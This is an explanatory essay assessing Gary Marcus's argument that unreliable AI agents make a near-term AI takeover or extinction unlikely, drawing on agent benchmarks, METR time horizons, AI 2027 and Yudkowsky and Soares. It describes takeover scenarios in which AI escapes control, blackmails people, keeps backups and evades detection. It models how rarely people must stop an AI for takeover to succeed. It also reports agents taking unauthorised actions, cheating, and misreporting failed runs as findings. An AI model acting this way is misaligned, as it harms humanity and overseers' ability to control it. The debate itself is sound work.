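# Gary Marcus on AI agent failures and the fear of losing control of AI

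## What Marcus argues, and what he does not

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist and a professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University. His early research was on how children learn the rules of language. He founded the machine-learning company Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016, and has become one of the best-known critics of the AI industry through his books, newsletter and testimony to the US Senate. He thinks an AI takeover or human extinction is very unlikely in the next few years, but he considers the AI products now on sale dangerous. He bases both opinions partly on how unreliable those products are.

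### Terms

The systems in dispute are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and solve tasks. A chatbot uses an LLM to answer questions. An AI agent takes actions through software over many steps. It might book a trip, rewrite a company's code or keep its accounts. Most agents today run on LLMs and share their best-known fault, the hallucination, which is a false statement or invented detail that a model presents as fact. An agent can act on a hallucination, for example by making a wrong payment, whereas a chatbot would just give a wrong answer.

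Capability is what a system can do at its best, and reliability is how consistently it does it. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) writes that the leading models have the capabilities of a Ferrari, but most people would usually be better off with the reliability of a Corolla. His example of a company that put reliability first is Waymo, which started its driverless taxi service in a small, sunny, newly built part of suburban Phoenix. By June 2026 its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. In Skorburg's view, the makers of LLM agents did the opposite and released very capable systems whose reliability lagged far behind.

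The time horizon, a common measure of agents, mixes the two qualities. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. A model with an eight-hour time horizon can do a day's skilled work, but it fails at such work half the time.

Two more terms describe future systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with cognitive abilities comparable to a human's. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in every field.

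### Three outcomes

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Writers often use the phrase for events of very different sizes, and Marcus's position is hard to follow without distinguishing three of them.

An unauthorised action is something an agent does that its operators did not permit, whether or not they can still stop it. If an agent deletes a database without permission, but the operators can cut off its access and restore the data, they have lost time and money but not control. Unauthorised actions are now frequent. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relayed a September 2026 Axios report about incidents at OpenAI and other companies, including one that involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm in the real world, and Marcus wanted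 to know about the rest.

A takeover means AI systems taking lasting power away from humanity, with or without killing people. The standard recent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters. A fictional company builds a series of ever stronger agents, and in the darker of two endings they escape human control and remake the surface of the Earth to suit themselves. In that ending, which Marcus quotes in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, little is left of humanity by 2035 except stored genomes and brain scans.

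Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict human extinction in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, they hold that the large AI companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. Extinction could also happen without an AI takeover, since people could use AI to start a catastrophic war.

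Researchers and commentators often give their views on this as a single number, p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. They differ on what they count. On Liron Shapira's podcast, one guest's figure of 0.1% covered only total extinction, while others include futures in which people survive but permanently lose power. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus put his own p(doom) at about 3% in July 2025, well above his figure a month earlier. What he counts is also unclear, because he begins the post with people literally going extinct and ends it with an AI that causes "significant harm to the world", which is a much lower bar.

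Marcus had been moved by the fear that someone with enormous wealth, political leverage and little caution (he named Elon Musk) might spread a poorly controlled AI across the world. He specified that the AI need not be very smart.

### The argument in five steps

Marcus nowhere sets out in one place a full argument from the failures of agents to the improbability of a takeover. A reader who puts his posts and interviews together gets something like this:

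1. Today's AI agents fail often.
2. They fail because LLMs imitate text without understanding it.
3. So agents that run on LLMs will not become robustly autonomous soon. Nobody will be able to give them a long, open-ended goal, leave them alone and count on the result.
4. A takeover would need robust autonomy, a motive and several further advances.
5. So a takeover or human extinction in the next few years is very unlikely.

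Marcus makes the case about agents himself, in nearly this order. In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, Marcus (2025) wrote that he knew of no agent that was reliable outside very narrow uses, blamed the failures on "mimicry" in place of understanding, and doubted that LLMs would ever be the right foundation. Frequent failure in one year is weak evidence about the next, because new products often fail and then improve. To support his prediction, Marcus therefore has to identify a cause of failure that more data and computing power will not remove, and he proposes the lack of understanding.

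Marcus's preferred remedy is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks, the technology behind LLMs, with explicit rules, symbols or models of the world. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* describes a group of researchers who think current machine learning needs to be supplemented with other methods, and names Marcus as one who wants to bring back symbolic reasoning.

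The word "soon" in the third step is somewhat doubtful. If LLMs cannot understand, then LLMs alone will not produce dependable agents. The claim about timing also assumes that no other approach will mature quickly, and Marcus is less definite about that. On the interview podcast Keen On America, he predicted that AGI would arrive after 2027, perhaps after 2050, but before 2100, and he thought the technology it needs had probably not been invented yet. In his critique of *AI 2027*, he doubted that AGI would arrive within three years but declined to promise that it would not arrive within ten. He still expects agents eventually to be among the greatest time-savers people have ever had.

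Marcus supplies only part of the fourth step, and the reader has to supply the rest. He listed conditions of this sort, including reliability and machine motives, as objections to *AI 2027*, where each event has to happen on schedule for the next to follow. The claim that *any* takeover would need them is a generalisation from that list. He came closest to a general statement in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television host Anderson Cooper that the human species might be gone in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) granted for the sake of argument that machines were trying to take over the world, that they were superintelligent, and that nobody could unplug them. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over now or will do so soon, and he thinks they will presumably become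 superintelligent but are not yet. Even under all three assumptions, he argued, someone would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence together lead to the death of every last person, and he had never seen anyone do so with sophistication.

Reliability is not among those assumptions. The five steps depend on a link between failing agents and a safe near future, which readers must therefore mostly supply themselves. The natural inference is that a takeover is a very long task against opponents who fight back, and that a system which blunders every few steps will give itself away or defeat itself. Skorburg says outright that the gap between capability and reliability protects people from a sudden takeover, "for now anyway", but adds that the gap will not stay open forever.

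Marcus doubts that AI systems want to rule, but that does not mean he trusts them. A system with no such wish can still do things its makers would have forbidden. To align an AI system is to make it pursue what people intend, and Marcus told an audience in December 2025 that "you can't really align" LLMs, as reported in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

Marcus does state the conclusion, most often about extinction, and some of his reasons don't depend on how well agents work. In July 2025 he recalled that he had earlier thought extinction vanishingly unlikely because humans are resourceful, genetically varied and spread across the planet, and because AI was unlikely to develop real malice any time soon. Evidence that LLM agents had become dependable would undercut much of the argument against a takeover, but it would not refute those points about survival.

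The disagreement over numbers is also narrower than the tone of the debate suggests. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee whose post Marcus reproduces, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Marcus's estimate of 3% is several times lower, if both are estimating the same risk, but still well above zero.

### Where "overblown" comes from

Marcus used the word "overblown" before the argument about agents began. He was talking about human extinction, in an interview with the news agency AFP published on 4 June 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. In *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*, Jammot (2023) writes that the technology's existential threats "may currently be" overblown, but only the last word is quoted from Marcus. The headline omits the qualification. The Chinese broadcaster CGTN ran most of the same interview under the title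 *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), which limits the claim to a single product. "Far-fetched", the other word often associated with Marcus's view of doom scenarios, is also Jammot's paraphrase in this interview.

His reason, which she quotes at length, was that he was not personally very concerned about extinction "at least for now, because the scenarios are not that concrete". He was objecting that the scenarios were vague, and did not tell AFP that AI made too many mistakes to be a threat.

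He then told Jammot, "We're building AI systems that we don't have very good control over." He thought this created many risks, though "maybe not literally existential" ones. One of his examples was a chain of human decisions in which somebody uses AI to manipulate the markets, the victims wrongly blame Russia, and the quarrel escalates towards nuclear war. Asked in effect whether that could wipe out humanity, he said he did not know. His more immediate fear was for democracy, because convincing fake images cost almost nothing to make and the people best at spreading disinformation would win elections.

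His decisions about what to sign in spring 2023 fit the same pattern. In March, Marcus signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. At the end of May, he did not sign a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did. Marcus asked why people who really believed in such a risk were working on the technology. He agreed with Altman that governments should create an agency to oversee AI, and warned against leaving the power to the companies.

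He has kept to roughly this position since. In *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*, his advice on the book by Yudkowsky and Soares was "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." He disagreed with Coxon's warning on the timing but found the account of how people inside the leading companies think "disconcerting (and plausible)", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*. In October 2026, he predicted that AI would cause deaths and dismissed industry self-regulation as insufficient, according to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026).

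A second thesis underlies these warnings. In March 2023, Marcus argued in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* that a mediocre and unreliable AI can do great harm if people give it enough access to the world. On that view, unreliability is a reason to keep agents away from the internet, and Marcus (2026) demanded this in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*.

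## Do agent failures show that language models cannot act reliably?

On 1 January 2025, Marcus predicted that AI agents would be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses. The heads of the leading companies had much higher expectations for the year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought AI would be able to do the work of a PhD student or an early-career professional, and Altman wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce". In August, in the post where he called agents mostly a dud, Marcus compared these forecasts with the products released by then and judged that his own had held up.

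Outside programming, agents remained unreliable for the rest of the year. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes how OpenAI's general-purpose ChatGPT Agent once spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex worked well, but no company produced an equivalent for other jobs. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the industry had been overpredicting and spoke of the "Decade of the Agent" instead.

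In another post from early 2025, Marcus (2025) expected no reliable agents in 2025, 2026 or 2027, and "probably not this decade, except in narrow use cases". This forecast depends on his claim that the failures come from LLMs themselves.

### The failure rates of 2025

Marcus's best-known number, a failure rate of 70% "on some tasks", came from a magazine report about AgentCompany, a benchmark built at Carnegie Mellon University. The original results are worse than his wording suggests, because 70% was the best model's failure rate across all the tasks. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulated a small software company with internal websites, shared files and a chat system in which LLMs played the other employees. It tested twelve models, including versions of Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Amazon's Nova, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, on 175 tasks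 in programming, project management, finance, administration and other office work. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks, while GPT-4o failed more than 91%.

Some of the failures were strange. One agent could not find the right colleague in the chat system, so it gave another user that colleague's name. Others got stuck on a welcome message because they could not click the "x" that closed it. Xu and colleagues wrote the instructions to be clear enough for a human employee to follow, but they did not have people attempt the tasks, so nobody knows what a human employee would have scored.

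Marcus's other main example was a bookkeeping test by Penrose, a New York research company. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* explains that the test measured how well popular LLMs could close the books of a real business, using a year of its financial data. Closing the books means making a company's records agree with its bank statements, its customers' debts and its own bills. The accounting firm GMA points out that small errors can compound, because each month starts from the balances of the last. Marcus expected the result to be typical of agents. He noted that Penrose had run the test before ChatGPT Agent came out, but said he would be surprised if the newer product did very differently.

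General-purpose models still had trouble with accounting in 2026. DualEntry, which sells accounting software, tested 19 of them on 101 accounting workflows, and the best was 77.3% accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. DualEntry has a commercial interest in finding that LLMs need accounting software around them, but a business could not use books with that many errors.

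### Is imitation the cause?

Marcus attributes these failures to mimicry. He argues that LLMs reproduce the kinds of words people use when they carry out a task but have "no concept of what it means to delete a database", so whether an agent blunders depends on what it happens to imitate. He thinks the same shallow understanding makes agents vulnerable to attackers. In a large test he cites, 1.45% of attacks succeeded against even the most secure system.

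The AgentCompany results suggest that some failures instead come from what developers have prioritized and from the software around the model. Agents did better at programming, which most people find hard, than at filling in spreadsheets or collecting information from colleagues. Xu and colleagues suspect this is because developers have put more effort into coding. Prominent benchmarks focus on coding, and much code is public, whereas companies keep their administrative and financial records private. The software around the model also made a difference. GPT-4o completed 8.6% of the tasks in one agent framework and 4.0% in another. Such failures should become less common as developers collect office data and improve the software.

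Marcus could answer that mimicry predicts the same pattern, since a mimic does best where it has the most examples to copy. But developers no longer rely only on copying. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success, whether or not a person wrote it down. This method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers find it harder to use where success is hard to define or takes a long time to show, as in choosing a research direction.

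"Mimicry" is therefore at best an incomplete description of the agents of 2026. They now seem to struggle where answers are hard to check at least as much as where there is little text to imitate. This does not prove that LLMs understand what they do, but it does mean that the failures of 2025 cannot establish Marcus's explanation, because ordinary gaps in training would have caused much the same failures.

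### How errors accumulate

Marcus's second argument does not depend on what LLMs understand. Agents' tasks often have many steps, and each step is another chance to make an error, so errors eventually cause a failure. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it would complete 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps almost never.

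A mistake ruins the job only if it stays uncorrected, however. If the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten, just one step in a thousand goes wrong for good, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises to about 90%. With an error rate *e* and a share *r* of errors repaired, the formula becomes (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% it gives these chances of success:

| Errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
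|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

If an agent leaves a tenth as large a share of its mistakes unrepaired, it can work ten times as long at the same risk. It can make quite a few mistakes and still finish a long job if it notices nearly all of them, but if it notices none, it will fail at long jobs even if it rarely makes a mistake. The strength of the argument from compounding errors therefore depends on how good the evidence is that agents miss their own mistakes.

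That evidence is mixed. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 tasks involving web browsing and file handling, and a simulated customer-service desk, from which they kept the 26 tasks without known faults. After each attempt, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

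Recent models were much better calibrated, meaning that when they reported 80% confidence they succeeded about 80% of the time. But an agent that succeeds on 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though its reports give no indication of which tasks it got wrong. To repair its mistakes, an agent needs what the paper calls discrimination, which means higher confidence in its successes than in its failures. Discrimination generally improved in newer models on the customer-service tasks, but on GAIA it did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the most recent models. Rabanser and colleagues asked for confidence only at the end of a task, so they did not directly measure how often agents notice a mistake partway through.

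*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one such slip. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It missed the error and presented these empty runs as a key finding about what the models could do.

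Programmers' tools catch many such errors automatically. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and a test suite shows which functions no longer work. A coding agent can use these reports to correct itself even if it judges its own work poorly. This is probably part of why agents became useful in programming first. No comparable tools exist for catching a misleading chart or a badly chosen experiment.

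### The record of 2026

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, by November 2026. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared human times with the difficulty of the tasks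 for AI, and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30. Models therefore needed little improvement to progress across that range. The growth since March 2025 is above that range, where longer tasks are harder for models.

METR's numbers also fit the compounding formula badly. At a constant error rate, a model's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR put its 80% horizon at only about an hour, which is less than a third of even the lowest figure in that range. The model failed more of the short tasks, and completed more of the long ones, than it would have if its errors were independent and occurred at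 a constant rate. Marcus's account of errors compounding step by step therefore describes only some of the failures. Many others probably come from tasks that a model handles badly at any length.

A computer can check the answers to all of METR's headline tasks. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. Work inside the AI companies shows a similar gap. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had built an "automated research intern" by September, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, based on figures the company published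 in November. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

For agents to succeed 80% of the time, the tasks have to be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated how long they could be from OpenAI's data, and his ratios imply about 12 minutes of human work. Extrapolations from METR's chart had suggested more than a day. The two estimates describe different work, since METR writes clear tasks that it knows people can finish. Employers have to deal with work more like that of OpenAI's researchers, who may give their agents some tasks that nobody could finish.

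Epoch AI applied a stricter standard. It gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results as it would an employee's (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October the leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Hong and colleagues wrote that the work on every task would have been rejected or sent back for revision. In a second round in November, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. Still, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that no model met the staff standard on any task. The scores exclude a simple chart-making task that Epoch had removed because a model could now usually do it in one try. Epoch has partly automated that job.

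Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability separately from capability. They ran every task five times and scored how consistent the results were. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. They also reworded instructions, deliberately made tools fail and combined the results with the confidence scores. Over two years of rapid gains in accuracy, overall reliability improved only a little. Agents coped well with broken tools but often had trouble with reworded requests, and larger models were often no more consistent than small ones. The newest models did break fewer rules, such as the one against changing a booking without authorisation. The study used two benchmarks with one agent set-up for each, so it covers a small part of what agents do, and it predates the strongest models of autumn 2026.

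Agents still often fail at long or open-ended work, as Marcus says, but no longer in the way he described in 2025. Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, still found areas where it fell well behind people, but he writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". Marcus had argued in early 2025 that nobody could build reliable agents without first solving the hallucination problem. If Mollick is right, developers have greatly reduced that problem, and agents still fall short for other reasons.

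### Coding agents and the neurosymbolic proposal

Marcus does not think better LLMs will close the gap. "They're building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools," he told Newport. In April 2026 he published a Fortune article titled "9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)".

His alternative is neurosymbolic AI with rich world models at its centre. A world model represents the things a system deals with and how actions change them. A bookkeeping agent built this way might keep an explicit ledger in which every payment leaves one account and enters another, and the ledger's rules would block any entry that did not balance. Marcus said in August 2025 that he could not see how agents would succeed without such an approach, and guessed that it received 1% of AI investment or less.

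Coding agents make it hard to judge whether Marcus has been right. An LLM that writes a program, compiles it, runs the tests and reads the error messages is combining a neural network with symbolic tools. Under a loose definition that is already neurosymbolic AI, and its success supports his view that neural networks need help from symbols. But in August 2025 he called for symbolic methods to be "more deeply integrated" throughout the system and for world models to be a central part of it. By that standard a coding agent is still an LLM with tools attached, and its success counts against his doubt that LLMs could ever be the right foundation.

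The definition matters less for the question of timing. If compilers and test suites count, companies can make LLM agents more dependable by adding tools, which they do quickly and at great expense, so progress doesn't have to wait for a neglected technology. If they don't count, agents have improved a great deal without the component Marcus considered necessary.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

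At the end of 2024, Marcus bet on a related forecast against Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. They listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. The odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and both men caution against reading them as a sign that Marcus had doubts.

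Some of the tasks are things an ordinary adult can do, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Others demand expert work without errors:

- biographies and obituaries without hallucinations
- legal briefs without invented cases
- more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, written from a description in plain language

The hardest tasks include producing Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. An AI system must also turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. A panel of judges will decide, and it may count a task as feasible even if nobody has built a product for it, as long as the task would need only modest resources (the two men suggest about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks per task). Ten separate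 systems would not count, though some tailoring to each task is allowed.

The bet was designed to test for AGI and is a poor test of whether agents can work dependably on their own. Marcus would win if AI did everything on the list except produce the prize-calibre book, screenplay and discovery, but an agent could run a company's accounts for years without being able to produce any of these. The coding task is a better test. Engineers have since used agents to rewrite very large programs, but in a rewrite the old program shows what the new one should do. The bet requires code written from a plain description, so the agent has to work out what counts as correct.

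Marcus's more relevant forecast is that reliable agents would probably not arrive this decade, which still has years left. Agents are not yet robustly autonomous in December 2026, but the forecast has lost much of its support. METR estimates that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued through 2027, models would complete half of all checkable tasks that take a skilled person about two months. Whether they could also be trusted with work that no computer can check would depend largely on how well they learn to notice their own mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues found that this ability had improved on one benchmark but not on the other.

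## Does unreliability make takeover or extinction unlikely?

Marcus made his fullest case against a takeover in May 2025, in his critique of *AI 2027*. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours calls the scenario a "narrative forecast" of AGI by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. In the story, a company finishes Agent-1, which is "great at helping with AI research", in late 2025. Agent-2 never stops learning. Agent-3 gains better memory and a way of thinking that carries more information than written words. By September 2027, Agent-4 does AI research better than any human, and 300,000 copies run at about 50 times human speed. Agent-5 follows in 2028 and surpasses the best humans in every field.

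Marcus accepted AI 2027's starting point, the "stumbling agents" of mid-2025, but doubted nearly everything after it. He thought agents were unlikely to stop stumbling within six months, and complained that the scenario never explains how anyone builds the later systems. Agent-2, for example, improves by training on synthetic data, which AI systems generate. Marcus agreed that this had worked for mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. But nobody can check an AI-generated answer about how a drone war between India and Pakistan would go, or what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy.

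### The calculation

Marcus then estimated the scenario's probability. He supposed that it needs eight conditions, each with a 5% chance of coming true, and that they are independent, so that one coming true makes the others no more likely. The chance of all eight is then 0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹, or about 4 in 100 billion. He considered 5% generous, and wrote that an asteroid was far more likely to hit him than the scenario was to happen.

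His examples of conditions included reliable agents, a new form of machine memory, particular political decisions, particular machine motives and a humanity that doesn't fight back. He did not list all eight or say where the 5% came from, and the result depends heavily on it. If each condition has a 50% chance, the chance of all eight is 0.4%. At 80% it is 17%, and at 90% it is 43%. Reaching Hubinger's 10% this way would require a chance of about 75% for each condition. The multiplication therefore cannot settle the dispute, because a disagreement about each condition leads to a far larger disagreement about the total.

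Marcus assumed independence "for simplicity", but that assumption does not fit the story, in which each agent helps to build the next. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI research takes off. Each condition has a 90% chance if it does, and only about a 0.5% chance if it doesn't. Each condition on its own still has a 5% chance, but the chance of all eight is about 2%, more than 500 million times Marcus's figure.

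He also conceded that if one condition is late, "the entire timeline is moved back". His multiplication, however, counts a late condition as one that never comes true. Marcus thought the scenario underestimates the time left to prepare by years or even decades, and that some of it, such as AI escaping human control completely, might never happen. Delays support his view of the next few years, but they don't make a later takeover less likely unless people use the time well. Kokotajlo's own date was already a little later than the scenario's. In *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (2025), a Machine Learning Street Talk debate with Marcus, Kokotajlo predicted AGI by 2028, while Marcus argued that basic cognitive problems from his 2001 research remained unsolved.

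### AI that does AI research

Marcus questioned the first step most closely. He saw a small chance that reliable agents that "truly advance AI research" would arrive by the end of 2025, and said it would be astounding if agents contributed fundamentally new ideas by then. He expected systems like Agent-1 to remain demos for years.

That expectation proved wrong within eighteen months. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes "breathtaking leaps" within a year in AI's ability to accelerate AI research. OpenAI's agents already do some well-defined research tasks without help.

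The size of the effect is less certain. The podcast host Rob Wiblin reviewed the evidence that AI progress is accelerating and found it impressive, but less decisive than it first appears. He noted that models still struggle with complex, real-world tasks.

Marcus's doubt that AI can come up with new ideas in AI research has held up better so far. METR's staff asked models to design tests and found no use for any of them. Agents can still speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people supply most of the ideas. But unless AI learns to come up with good ideas itself, progress will at some point be limited by how quickly people can think of things to try.

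### Other routes and second attempts

To explain why people find *AI 2027* convincing, Marcus cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that illustrates how details make a story more convincing but less probable. They described an outspoken, politically committed woman called Linda, and most people thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

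By the same logic, a takeover of some kind is more probable than the particular one in *AI 2027*, just as a person is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller. Marcus's calculation therefore doesn't show that takeover in general is unlikely. Any detailed story about the next ten years would have a tiny probability, including one in which everything goes well. Marcus's own 3% estimate of July 2025 is hundreds of millions of times higher than the figure he calculated two months earlier, because he had thought of a different route to disaster.

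A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) thinks humanity could lose all its power and go extinct, either quickly through a rogue AI or gradually. The contributor thinks this may be more likely than not, and wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) why it tells a detailed story. Many people said that some sort of AI takeover could happen, but he and his colleagues knew of no good scenario that plausibly played events all the way through. Marcus had complained in 2023 that extinction scenarios were "not that concrete". A critic who rejects scenarios for being vague cannot fairly reject a detailed one just because its details are unlikely to all come true. Marcus's better complaint is that *AI 2027*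 did not estimate how likely the alternatives were.

Marcus used the multiplication argument again that autumn in his *Times Literary Supplement* review of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. In the book's story, AIs decide to build biological weapons and blackmail everyone in their way, everyone gives in, and the authorities notice nothing. Marcus objected that a string of improbabilities gives "really long odds". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the AI in the story does not need every step to succeed, because it tries several approaches, keeps backups and plans for many of its moves to fail.

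How far this answer helps depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose an AI has to complete eight steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *s*. After a failed attempt, people notice and stop the AI for good with probability *d*, and otherwise it tries again. Its chance of completing a step is *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*). With Marcus's 5% for *s*, the results are:

| Failures after which people stop the AI | Chance of completing one step | Chance of completing all eight |
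|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 4 in 100 billion |
| 1 in 2 | 10% | 7 in 1 billion |
| 1 in 20 | 51% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% | 25% |

The model favours the AI by giving it unlimited time and assuming its opponents learn nothing from its failures. Still, it shows that even a very clumsy AI could succeed if people rarely stopped it.

The unreliability of agents helps Marcus's argument most here, because systems that blunder are easier to catch and their early failures warn people before stronger systems arrive. But the warnings only help if people act on them. Mowshowitz wrote that anyone who expected people to turn off all the server farms at the first sign of trouble was not paying enough attention to the world in 2025. He also thinks people will probably put AI in charge without the AI pushing them. The AI would then not need to complete a long series of secret steps.

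### Does an AI need a motive?

*AI 2027* says that training a model to follow instructions "bakes in a basic personality and 'drives'". For example, an agent that understands its task is more likely to succeed, so training strengthens its tendency to seek a clear understanding. The agent may also come to present its results in the best possible light. Marcus replied that developers had been training models to follow instructions all along, and that no model had developed drives "in any deep sense whatsoever". The psychologist Steven Pinker considers it deeply unlikely that machines will ever choose to enslave people. Marcus thinks it is possible but very far from certain.

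However, the drives in the scenario don't have to be deep. A chess program has no wish to win, but it still finds winning moves. An AI system could likewise pursue a goal persistently without feeling anything about it. AI systems also don't need malice to do things their makers did not intend or to "cheat", and Josh Marshall of Talking Points Memo, who shares much of Marcus's scepticism about doom forecasts, writes that they often do both.

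Marcus's review of the book pointed out that existing AI systems had shown no malice. Mowshowitz replied that Yudkowsky and Soares expect indifference, not malice. People also destroy many things they have nothing against because those things are in their way. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". On this view, the good record of past systems is not reassuring, because they were too weak to carry out a plan with that effect.

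This reply removes the need for malice, but Soares's argument still depends on a large assumption, that the AI has a goal that more resources would always help it achieve. An agent can be persistent and still have a limited goal. An agent closing a company's books may work around every obstacle, but it has finished when the accounts balance. Mowshowitz makes the same assumption as Soares when he writes that a sufficiently superintelligent AI, built with anything like current techniques, "will effectively maximize some goal". It is an open question whether training on many limited tasks would produce a system like that.

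Unreliability gives some protection here too, because an agent that loses track of its task cannot pursue any goal for long. But customers want agents that keep going until the job is done. If developers manage to build them, this protection will disappear, whatever the agents' goals are.

### Extinction

Marcus argues more convincingly about extinction. On 15 May 2025 he debated Shapira in Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025). Shapira put p(doom) at about 50%, and Marcus put it below 1% because humans are varied, dispersed and resourceful. Marcus later wrote that a catastrophe still seemed likely to him. He thought people could eventually stop most of the disasters others describe, such as an attack with home-made biological weapons, although the damage might be great.

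In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Shapira still put the probability of doom at 50% in 2026. He bases this figure on three claims, none of which depends on how well today's agents work. He holds that "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, that developers will fail to align the first such systems, and that even a world with aligned superintelligence would end up in a lethal state. He defended these claims against a series of challengers in June 2026 in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*.

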